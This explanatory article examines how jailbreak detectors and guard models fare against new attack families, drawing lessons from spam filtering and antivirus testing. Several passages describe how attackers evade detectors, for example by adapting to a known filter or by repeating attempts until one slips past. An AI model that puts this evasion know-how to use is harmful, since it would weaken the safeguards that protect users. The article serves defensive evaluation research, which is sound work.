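# How safety classifiers trained on known jailbreaks fare against novel attack families

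## What a detector learns, and how its failure on new attacks is measured

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or a phishing campaign. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer such a request anyway. Retraining a large model against every new jailbreak is slow and expensive, so developers also build detectors, which are classifiers that score an input or output and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors are simple statistical models. Others, called guard models, are language models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to check another language model's inputs or outputs.

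Most detectors learn from known attacks but must then catch attacks that did not exist when training ended. Spam filters and antivirus software faced the same problem earlier. A jailbreak usually has two parts, and a detector can learn to recognise either. The payload is the harmful request, and the wrapping is the rest of the prompt, which makes the model answer. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled ten months of dated jailbreaks and ordinary chatbot requests. About 3,000 of their 3,900 attack prompts come from only 76 wrappings. They gave each prompt its own payload so that a detector could not score well by memorising common harmful phrases. A detector could still learn to recognise those 76 wrappings very well without getting any better at recognising new ones.

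### From a score to a flag

A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. The usual way to set the threshold is to run the detector on harmless inputs and pick the score that only a chosen fraction of them exceed. With 1,000 harmless inputs and a chosen fraction of 1%, ten score above the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes this method formally. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

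How many false positives a service can live with depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that a million requests contain 1,000 attacks. For one guard model, which they trained on the first month of their data and then left alone, Piet and colleagues report the detection rate at two thresholds:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
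| Attacks flagged, of 1,000 | 980 | 958 |
| Harmless requests flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.9% | 49.0% |

The looser threshold catches 22 more attacks at the price of 8,991 more false alarms, and only about one flag in eleven is right. A perfect detection rate would hardly help: with all 1,000 attacks flagged and the false positive rate still at 1%, the share of correct flags would be 9.1%. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

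share of flags that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

and when π is small, F multiplies nearly all of the traffic.

Operators seldom know the attack rate π precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting results over a range of rates. Its example is a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the interventions are correct. At one in a thousand, the formula gives about 8%.

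Most published evaluations skip this step. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in a neighbouring field, the detection of agents (language models that act through software tools) that an attacker has hijacked. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of the flags from one detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained would be correct. That 7.6% rises to 11.7% if the harmless sessions include only ordinary ones, and falls to 3.9% if they include only deliberately difficult ones.

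The same detector had a seemingly respectable AUC of 0.879. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare attacks are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in deployment. For example, a detector that scores every attack above 94% of harmless inputs and below the other 6% has an AUC of 0.94. At a threshold that allows a 5% false positive rate, it flags no attacks, because the highest-scoring 5% of harmless inputs all score above them.

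Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 against the SAA attack family, but it detected 11.4% of those attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. Loosening the threshold raised detection to 100% and increased the measured false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

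The choice of harmless inputs can also make the threshold unreliable. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, but on prompts from real users the false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. A detection rate is therefore not very informative without a false positive rate measured on realistic traffic.

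Flagging an attack does not always prevent harm, because many jailbreaks would fail even without a detector. Researchers track this separately with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. This rate is also hard to measure. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

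### What counts as a new attack

Studies that report success on "unseen" attacks can mean different things by the word. Sometimes only the payload is new, and the wrapping is already familiar to the detector. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes such a test, using jailbreaks whose goals did not appear in the detector's calibration data. In other studies the new attack is a variant, which is a modified attack from a known family. An attack family is a group of attacks that share one technique, whatever their wording or payload. The hardest case is an attack from a new family, whose technique appears nowhere in the training data.

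A detector can catch altered versions of known attacks and still miss new families. The clearest evidence comes from outside language models. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) studied detectors that score records of network traffic. The original plan was to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, with a few whole families left out of training as a sanity check, but the check failed. At a 1% false positive rate, and under the worst alterations within a plausible limit, four detectors flagged between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks. When retrained without a given family and then tested on it, they caught on average 76.2% (a random forest), 40.2% (XGBoost, another method built from decision trees), and 25.8% and 22.8% (two neural networks). The random forest and XGBoost each caught 99.7% of the altered attacks, but the random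 forest caught nearly twice as many attacks from new families. These gaps may not be the same size for prompts, but they are reason enough not to accept a result on altered attacks as evidence about new families.

Whether an attack counts as a variant or a new family depends partly on how the researcher groups attacks. All four of Zaro's detectors caught every distributed denial-of-service attack without having trained on any, probably because the training data still included similar, ordinary denial-of-service attacks. If Zaro had counted the two as one family, the random forest's average would have dropped from 76% to about 72% at best, with no change in the detector.

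*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise definition of when a jailbreak method counts as new. It describes each known method by the distribution of activations it produces in the target model, then tests whether the current stream of attacks fits any of those distributions. A switch from one known method to another changes the traffic but does not count as novel; only a method from outside the list does. According to the paper's analysis, the closer a new method is to a known one, the longer the test takes to recognise it as new. An ordinary detector only has to recognise the method as an attack, so a close resemblance is more likely to help it.

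### Drift and adaptive attackers

Drift is change over time in the inputs a detector receives, whether or not anyone is trying to evade it. Harmless users cause some of it because they ask for different things as they get used to chatbots. Changing fashions among attackers cause more. Piet and colleagues took many of their jailbreaks from a website where visitors voted for the ones that worked, and different prompts dominated at different times of the year.

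An adaptive attacker changes the attack to get past the particular detector in use. Such attackers are much harder to defend against, and most studies leave them out. Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know about the detector or does not try to get around it, Tehabsim and colleagues also consider only attackers who do not adapt, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers. Adaptation is separate from novelty of technique. Someone may invent a new family to get past a chatbot's own training without knowing that a detector exists, while an adaptive attacker may need only a variant of a known attack.

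### Four ways to test

Researchers use four main designs to estimate how well a detector will perform on inputs it has not seen. Roughly from easiest to hardest for the detector, they are the random split, the time-ordered split, the held-out dataset and the held-out family.

In a random split, researchers shuffle all their examples, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. The result shows whether the detector has learned this collection and gives a reasonable ceiling on its performance, but it is almost no help in predicting how the detector will handle new attacks. One reason is that a paraphrase of a training example can land in the test set. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) guards against this by keeping every paraphrase and altered copy of an example on the same side of the split.

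Even after copies are removed, there is a larger problem, because the detector may be recognising where an example came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. One of those five is an archive of Enron emails, and a detector can label all of them correctly by learning what the emails look like, without learning anything about attacks. Such cues are easy to find, since a simple classifier using activations identified the source dataset for 89% of prompts. In a benchmark of hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues found that searching for five fixed strings was enough to reach an AUC of 0.998. With a random split, every source in the test set is also in the training set, so a detector that relies on these cues appears skilled at spotting attacks.

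A time-ordered split, long used in malware research, trains on earlier examples and tests on later ones. It comes closest to how a detector ages in use, and it captures changes in harmless traffic as well as in attacks. When Zaro replaced the random split with a time-ordered one, the random forest's detection rate fell only from 100% to 99.5%, while one neural network's fell from 99.9% to 96.2%. False positive rates rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%, against a target of 1%. This design cannot show why performance fell, and if no new attack family appeared during the test months, it cannot show how the detector would handle one. The dates can also be unreliable. For the jailbreaks from the voting website, Piet and colleagues used the day a prompt's votes peaked as the day it appeared.

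A held-out-dataset test uses a dataset that contributed no examples to training. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) uses 18 datasets for training and nine others for its harder test, after removing duplicates within and across datasets. The detector no longer benefits from familiar sources, and scores usually drop; Fomin found AUC 8 to 16.5 points lower than under a random split. However, a dataset collected by another team may be full of old attack families in a new format, in which case the test measures sensitivity to format. Fomin also warns that if all the datasets were created in similar ways, the test will understate the drop in deployment.

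A held-out-family test leaves one attack family out of training and then measures detection on that family. Of the four designs, it is the most direct test of how a detector handles new techniques. However, the held-out family may come from the same dataset as the training examples, so the source may still be familiar to the detector. Fomin makes this point about TaskTracker, an earlier detector whose developers held out types of attack but trained and tested within the same datasets. Holding out both the attack family and its source dataset would be a stricter test than holding out either alone.

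Some detectors do well on held-out attack families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a mean detection rate of 99.98% over four held-out families of attacks that extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, with no false positives. This is a strong result, but on a narrow class of attacks that all share one goal. Each round also had only about 1,000 harmless test prompts, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the million requests in the example above would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

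A failure in a single run can be misleading too. One of Zaro's neural networks caught 88.2% of an unseen attack family in one run and none of it in the other four, though only the random sampling and the network's starting state had changed. The choice of measure also matters. On unseen port scans, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 but caught only 10% at a 1% false positive rate. A held-out-family test uses attacks fixed in advance, so it doesn't measure how a detector would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

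### Three candidate predictors

Researchers have three main ideas about what might help a detector catch attack families that were not in its training data. The first is to train it on a wide variety of attacks, so that a new one is more likely to resemble something in the training data. The second is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, in the hope that signs of a harmful request persist in the activations when the wording changes. The third is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against the current version of the model they are training and then train it on them.

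## Spam filters from 1998 onwards

The first spam filters used handwritten rules, which people had to keep rewriting as junk mail changed. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft instead trained a classifier on 1,538 example messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the legitimate mail. Adding about 35 hand-picked phrases barely helped. Adding about 20 cues that had little to do with wording, such as the sender's type of domain and the time of day, raised detection to 98.3% and cut false positives to zero, though the test included only 76 legitimate messages.

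The filter did worse in a trial on one person's complete mail. After training on 2,593 messages from the previous year, it caught 36 of the next week's 45 junk messages (80%) and flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones as junk. The earlier test had used saved mail, from which people had deleted many of the legitimate messages they had read.

Four years later, the programmer Paul Graham reported much better results in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). After training on about 4,000 spams and 4,000 legitimate messages, his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. He trained and used it only on his own mail, where the name of a programming language was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. He wanted every user to have a personal filter, partly so that spammers could not tune one message to get past all of them.

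### How a naive Bayes filter combines evidence

Both filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For each word, the filter compares how often it appears in spam with how often it appears in legitimate mail, and then multiplies the ratios:

odds of spam = (number of spams / number of legitimate messages) × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class. This assumption is false, so the resulting probabilities are often too extreme, but they can still rank messages usefully.

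Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that a message contains three informative words:

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| free | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| tonight | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

The odds are 100 × 10 × 0.2, or 200 to 1, which is a probability of 99.5%. Graham's filter flagged anything above 90%, so it would flag this message. Suppose the next wave of spam sells something else, and "refinance" is replaced by a product name that wasn't in the filter's training data. Graham gave unknown words a spam probability of 0.4, which is a ratio of about 0.67. The odds drop to 1.3 to 1, the probability drops to 57%, and the message gets through.

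What the filter learned about "refinance" is still true, but the new spam doesn't contain the word. The arithmetic is the same whether the sender changed the wording to get past the filter or had a new product to sell. Once users have reported enough of the new spam for the product name to have a ratio of 100, the odds return to 200 to 1.

### How fast spam changed

Many researchers still treated spam as a fixed collection of texts to sort, an approach Fawcett (2003) argued against in *"In vivo" spam filtering*. He searched an archive of spam from 2002 for words whose weekly counts jumped well above their average for the year. Some words, such as "free" and "click", kept coming back. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in week 18, during a money-transfer scam, and "christmas" surged late in the year. The daily proportion of spam in one person's mailbox also varied, ranging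 from 32% to 90% within a single month.

Pu and Webb's 2006 study, *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, tracked the techniques spammers used to construct messages by measuring how often each rule in SpamAssassin matched from month to month. SpamAssassin is a free filter with hundreds of rules that each look for one sign of spam. Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, report that of the 495 techniques in Pu and Webb's study, 48% died out or nearly did, 13% persisted and 39% followed a mixed pattern. When Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 spams from 2003 to 2007, the figures were 51%, 31% and 18%. The agreement on extinction is weaker than it looks because Irwin and Friedman used a different version of SpamAssassin, had to devise their own definitions, and counted techniques that had hardly appeared in the first place as "extinct".

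In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007. It was best suited to spam from the year before it came out, even though its developers had dropped 231 rules and added 367, more than half of its total of 636.

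These percentages measure how often a release was the best match for a message, not how often it detected spam, since a release can flag a message without being the best match. The study could not measure false positives because the archive contained no legitimate mail. It did find that old kinds of spam persisted. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for only about 60% of messages, and some techniques became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect them.

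Guerra and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 2,500 spams in which Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly. A component that stayed constant over time accounted for 70% of the information in SpamAssassin's results, and a changing component accounted for 16%. Both this and findings that spam changes quickly can hold if most spam keeps its familiar features while a smaller part changes fast. A filter's misses, however, will tend to come from the part that changes.

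A test of learned filters over a longer period is harder to interpret. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Bhuthegowda (2018) trained filters on one year's spam and tested them on other years between 2000 and 2016. Accuracy fell steeply for the filter trained on spam from 2000, which had few examples to learn from. The filters trained on 2005, 2010 and 2015 did well on nearly every year. However, all the legitimate mail came from the Enron archive, which Fomin later found among the datasets for jailbreak detectors. The names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail, so the filters had partly learned to recognise Enron mail, which they could do equally well in any year.

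Spam changed more abruptly around 2006 with the rise of image spam, which carries its sales text in a picture. The security company Kaspersky named graphical techniques as the distinguishing feature of that year's spam. A filter that counts words can still use the headers and any surrounding text, but not the words in the picture. Image spam was therefore a new attack family that more training on the same inputs could not fully counter. Email providers turned to matching the images themselves.

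### The filter and the sender as players in a game

Methods for handling drift account for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled that dependence as a game between a filter and a sender who knows exactly how the filter works.

In the experiments, the filter earned 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 for each missed spam. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it flagged, depending on the version. The sender earned 20 points for each spam that got through, minus points deducted for disguising it. In the simplest version, the sender could only add words and lost 1 point for each word added.

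Let x be the original spam, L(x) the logarithm of its odds of being spam, t the filter's threshold on that scale, and W(x, x′) the cost of changing x into x′. If the filter would flag x, the sender's best response is to find

x* = the cheapest x′ for which L(x′) ≤ t

and send x* if W(x, x*) is less than 20. Otherwise the disguise costs more than it earns, and the sender leaves x alone. Taking logarithms turns the product of word ratios into a sum, so each possible change has a price and lowers the score by a known amount. The sender needs the cheapest set of changes that lowers it far enough.

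The filter then adjusts its rule on the assumption that the sender has done this. For every message x′ that arrives, it works out which original spams the sender would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the sender would send as x′

The sum includes x′ only if the spammer would have left it unchanged. The probability of x′ among legitimate messages stays the same, because their senders aren't disguising anything. A borderline message becomes more suspicious if it is the easiest disguise for a lot of common spam. A message that looks like blatant spam can become less suspicious, because a spammer who could easily have disguised it would have done so.

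Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10 for each false positive, they found:

| Filter and sender | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate messages flagged, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, sender adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adjusted filter, sender adds words | 93 | 0 |
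| Ordinary filter, sender substitutes synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adjusted filter, sender substitutes synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from catching 80% of the spam to catching none. The adjusted rule recovered all of this loss when the sender added words and about three-quarters of it when the sender used synonyms.

These gains depend on the filter knowing a great deal about the sender, including which changes the sender can make, what each one costs and what a delivered spam is worth. The sender, meanwhile, tries to evade the old filter and doesn't anticipate the adjustment. The result is therefore good evidence about a known kind of change but much weaker evidence about a technique that the filter's designers never listed. Dalvi and colleagues also repeated the game for several rounds, and it did not settle even with a fixed set of moves. Words that helped the sender in one round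 became signs of spam in the next, then fell out of use and became helpful again, and the filter's score swung between two values.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) showed that a sender can find a filter's weaknesses without the perfect knowledge that earlier work had assumed.

Language models have since made rewording a message almost free. In the game, this lowers W for any change of wording, while the price of a new domain name or mail server stays the same. This should hurt filters that use only the text more than filters that also check where a message came from.

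### What kept filters useful

Spam filters stayed useful largely because people kept correcting them. When a user marks a message as spam, the filter gets a new labelled example, often from a campaign that is still running. Microsoft's Hotmail once used a filter that was trained on mail from 20 users and not updated for months. It later used one that drew on labels from more than 100,000 volunteers a day. Microsoft needed labels that quickly because spammers sometimes adapted, within a week of deployment, to techniques that had worked well on years of old mail.

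In online learning, a filter learns continuously as messages are labelled. From 2005 to 2007 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations with US government support, ran a track that tested spam filters this way. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes the standard test, in which the filter classifies messages in the order they arrived and receives the correct label after each one. Real users label messages more slowly and less thoroughly, so the 2006 track added a test with delayed labels and another with active learning, in which the filter selects which messages to have labelled.

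Under these conditions, filters did about as well on new mail as on old mail. Filters trained on recent spam also did much better than those trained on mail even a few weeks old. These findings suggest that spam was changing without necessarily getting harder to detect, and that a filter could keep up if its labels were recent. But the standard test doesn't measure how long a filter stays accurate without new labels, since the filter is never more than one message out of date.

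Frequent retraining also has to be computationally practical. *Relaxed Online SVMs*, an entry in the 2007 track, used support vector machines, which are accurate but take a lot of computation to train. It reduced the computation by using an approximate solution and training only on a sliding window of messages.

A filter may need more than new examples if it keeps looking for the same words. In *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering*, Delany, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) studied a filter that stores past messages and compares each new one with them. Adding recent messages and periodically reselecting the features to compare both helped it follow drift. In *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006) found that one regularly updated filter of this type followed drift at least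 as well as an ensemble, which combines the votes of several classifiers. This suggests that regular updating matters more than an elaborate design.

Filters also gained from evidence that is harder to change than text. Sahami and colleagues had already gained more from non-text cues than from extra phrases. Later researchers studied the machines and networks that sent the spam. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster analysed more than 10 million spam messages that one collection point received over 18 months, to learn which address ranges they came from and how long each machine kept sending. If a few ranges send most of the spam, blocking those ranges stops it regardless of what the messages contain.

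Spammers could also change their machines, although this cost them more. In *Behavioral Characteristics of Spammers and Their Network Reachability Properties*, Duan, Gopalan and Yuan examined 25 million emails sent to a US university over two months. Of the mail servers that sent only spam, 93% sent just a few messages each, which leaves little time to build up a bad reputation. Virus Bulletin's *An update on spamming botnets* (2009) reports that the hijacked computers behind 2 million spam messages from 2006 to 2009 were also spreading widely across the internet's address space. Sender signals therefore lost value over time too, and supplemented retraining rather than replacing it.

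### Where the comparison with jailbreaks breaks down

Jailbreaks are probably much rarer than spam. Irwin and Friedman cite an estimate that spam made up as much as 80% of all attempts to send email. At that rate, if a filter catches 95% of spam with a 1% false positive rate, 99.7% of its flags are correct. If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak, as in the earlier example, fewer than one in ten of the same filter's flags would be correct. A large spam campaign also produces thousands of examples, while a new jailbreak may appear only a few times before it does harm.

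User reports are also harder to get for jailbreaks than for spam. People report spam because they are its targets, but the person who receives the answer to a jailbreak is usually the attacker, who has good reason not to report it. Developers therefore have to find and label new attacks by other means, which makes jailbreak detectors harder to retrain.

Spammers are also less free than jailbreak attackers to change their messages. Graham called the message their Achilles heel, because it has to reach a human reader and still sell something. The wrapping of a jailbreak only has to work on a language model, so an attacker may be able to change it much more before it stops being useful.

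Spam filters and jailbreak classifiers differ most in how much harm a single miss can do. Fawcett describes a missed spam as a "slight irritation" and a lost legitimate message as potentially critical, which is why spam filters usually let doubtful messages through. Spam is also profitable only in bulk. Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million messages, so a filter that stops 95% of a campaign may make it unprofitable. But someone who wants help with a dangerous weapon may need only one answer. If a detector has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it.

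## Malware detectors and the measurement of decay, from the 2000s to 2026

Antivirus testers measured how a detector's performance changes over time without new labels, which the standard spam test could not do. They stopped a product's updates on a chosen day and had it scan malware that appeared afterwards.

An antivirus product recognises known malicious files by signatures, which are patterns taken from those files. It also applies broader rules, called heuristics, to detect traits that many malicious files share. Updates add new signatures daily or hourly, and many products also check files against an online database that the company keeps current. Without updates or an internet connection, the product can use only its old signatures and heuristics.

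### Antivirus products with frozen updates

For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010), the independent testing organisation AV-Comparatives froze 20 products on 10 February 2010, then had them scan 27,271 malicious files that first appeared between 11 and 18 February. The products detected between 11% and 63% of the files, with a median of 50%. In AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010), the same products had detected between 81.8% and 99.6% of 1.2 million malicious files from the preceding months, with a median of 97.5%.

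The products that did worst on known malware also did badly on new malware, but a high score on known malware did not guarantee a high score on new malware. TrustPort, PC Tools and Symantec each caught about 99% of the known files, but 63%, 17% and 43% of the new ones, respectively.

Part of the drop has nothing to do with new malware, because the products were online for the first test and offline for the second. For three of them, AV-Comparatives also reported how they did on known malware without a connection:

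| Product | Known malware, online | Known malware, offline | New malware, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 98.9% | 94.9% | 38% |
| Panda | 99.2% | 73.3% | 63% |
| Trend Micro | 90.7% | 68.5% | 26% |

Panda lost more from being offline than from the new files, while almost all of McAfee's drop came with the new files.

A product can also score better on new malware by flagging more files, including harmless ones. K7 and eScan both caught half of the new files, but on a collection of harmless files K7 raised 193 false alarms and eScan raised one. Files are also not equally new to every company. When AV-Comparatives checked data shared by antivirus companies, it found that some had seen certain files months or years before others.

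The magazine and testing body Virus Bulletin added a finer time scale with its "reactive and proactive" test, described in *11 out of 26 anti-virus products fail VB100 certification* (2009). The test uses four sets of malware, grouped by the week the files were first seen: one for each of the three weeks before companies submit their products, and one for the week after. The first three sets show how quickly a company reacts to new malware, and the fourth shows how well its product does before the company has had a chance to react.

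Hawes (2010), in *VB100*, ran this test on 60 products with 8,000 to 9,000 files in each weekly set. He repeatedly notes a steep drop in the final week. Products from TrustPort and G DATA, which each combined two scanning engines, held up much better. But nine of the 60 products used the same engine and four others shared a second one, so the test produced fewer than 60 independent results.

By the time of the results that Virus Bulletin (2017) published, the test used five-day periods. The medians for the 30 products with scores were:

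| Files first seen | Median detection rate |
|---|---|
| 6 to 10 days before the freeze | 94% |
| 1 to 5 days before | 91% |
| 1 to 5 days after | 73% |
| 6 to 10 days after | 52% |

Every product did worse just after the freeze than just before it, and all but one fell further in the next five days. Nine of the 30 scored between 51.4% and 51.9% in the last period, probably because they also shared an engine.

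A loss of about 40 points in ten days is very fast, but variants of old malware may account for most of the misses. A signature can be so narrow that it misses a slightly altered copy of an old program. These tests mix such variants with new families, so the loss doesn't mean that half of all malware came from new families.

Watching what a program does can catch some of the files that a scan misses. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), testers ran each file that a product's scan had missed to see whether the product would then stop it. The 12 products stopped between 47% and 99% of 1,463 new files, and half of them stopped at least 86%. The comparison with 2010 is loose, since the files were different and companies could choose whether to take part, but it suggests that behaviour is harder to disguise than the contents of a file. This is also a reason to check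 a language model's answers as well as its prompts. However, the malware has to start running first, and in several cases a product warned about one component while the rest did its damage.

### How a random split lets new families into training

Academic researchers were meanwhile training classifiers on malware and reporting near-perfect results, with F1 scores as high as 0.99 for Android apps. F1 combines two quantities. If P is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and D is the detection rate, then

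F1 = 2PD / (P + D)

It is high only when both are high.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that much of this success came from how researchers had set up their tests. They assembled 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on a file, had flagged it, and as harmless if none had. They left out apps with one to three flags, which made up about 13% of the archive they drew on. Those apps are probably among the hardest to classify, so even their strictest tests may slightly overstate how well detectors perform.

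They tested three published detectors. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. MaMaDroid applies a random forest to patterns in how an app's functions call one another. The third is a deep neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN.

The developers of all three had used random splits or k-fold cross-validation, a similar method that divides the data into k parts and tests on each in turn after training on the others. When apps from every year and family are pooled, nearly every family in the test set also has members in the training set. Members of a family are closely related, so one training example may be enough for a detector to recognise many of the others. In deployment, a new family has no members in the training set.

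Changing only the dates of the apps, and keeping malware at 10% throughout, gave these F1 scores:

| How the apps were divided | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

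The deep network did about as well as DREBIN under cross-validation and averaged 0.64 over the two later years, so its score fell less than those of the other two detectors.

The second row is the most informative about families. In both the second and fourth rows, the detectors train and test on different periods, yet both did much better on older malware than on newer malware. Pendlebury and colleagues think this is because later training data still contains members of older families, whereas earlier data can't contain families that don't exist yet. If they are right, a good part of the decay comes from new families. The evidence is indirect, though, because they didn't score new and old families separately.

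### Rules for a realistic test

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a test that is meant to predict performance in use:

1. Every app in the training set is older than every app in the test set.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in the real world.

Only the first rule was already familiar. If a test breaks the second rule, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones. When the malware is older than the harmless apps, for instance, any feature introduced in a recent version of Android suggests that an app is harmless. Jailbreak tests can have the same fault. In Fomin's collection, for example, the Enron emails are more than twenty years older than the attacks.

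The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. MaMaDroid's best published score, 0.99, came from data that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share to 90% in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 and DREBIN scored 0.94, even with the apps in the right order. A useless detector that flags every app would score 0.95 on the same data, because its precision would be 0.9 and its detection rate 1.

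Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. The rule that a dataset should match the real share applies only to the test set, so developers can train on whatever mixture works best.

### One number for decay

A detector tested month by month produces a series of scores, which makes two detectors awkward to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT. Let f(k) be the detector's score in test period k, and let N be the number of periods. Then

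AUT(f, N) = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum, over k from 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2

Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores. Suppose a detector's F1 scores over four periods are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The neighbouring pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, which add to 2.10, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70. A detector that scored 1 in every period would have an AUT of 1.

AUT averages a detector's scores over time, so it doesn't show how fast they fall. A detector that scored 0.7 in all four periods would also have an AUT of 0.70, and so would one that climbed from 0.5 to 0.9. DREBIN beat the deep network for the first few months but had a lower AUT over 24 months (0.58 against 0.64), so someone who can retrain every quarter might prefer DREBIN.

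AUT also works with other scores in place of F1, and breaking F1 into its parts shows where the losses were:

| Detector | AUT for F1 | AUT for precision | AUT for detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Deep network | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The three are almost level on precision. When MaMaDroid flagged an app it was usually right, but it missed four-fifths of the malware.

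A detector trained on a larger share of malware flags apps more readily. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 50%, MaMaDroid's AUT for F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.53. It caught 3,000 more malicious apps over the two years but wrongly flagged 3,886 more harmless ones. With roughly 65,000 harmless apps in the test period, the false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to more than 6%. That rate may be tolerable for a company that checks its flags by hand, but not for a chatbot with a million requests a day. For the deep network, the best training mixture raised the AUT only from 0.64 to 0.65.

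The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) covers 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. It again found that performance could be up to 50% lower in realistic tests. It added case studies of malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced. Malware detectors evidently don't all decay at the same rate, so a rate measured on Android apps can't be applied to other kinds of files, let alone to prompts.

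### Twelve years of Android malware

The longest record comes from Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*. They collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing, and sorted the malware into 1,380 families. They then trained four common types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year, and never updated them. The table gives average detection rates, with false positive rates in brackets:

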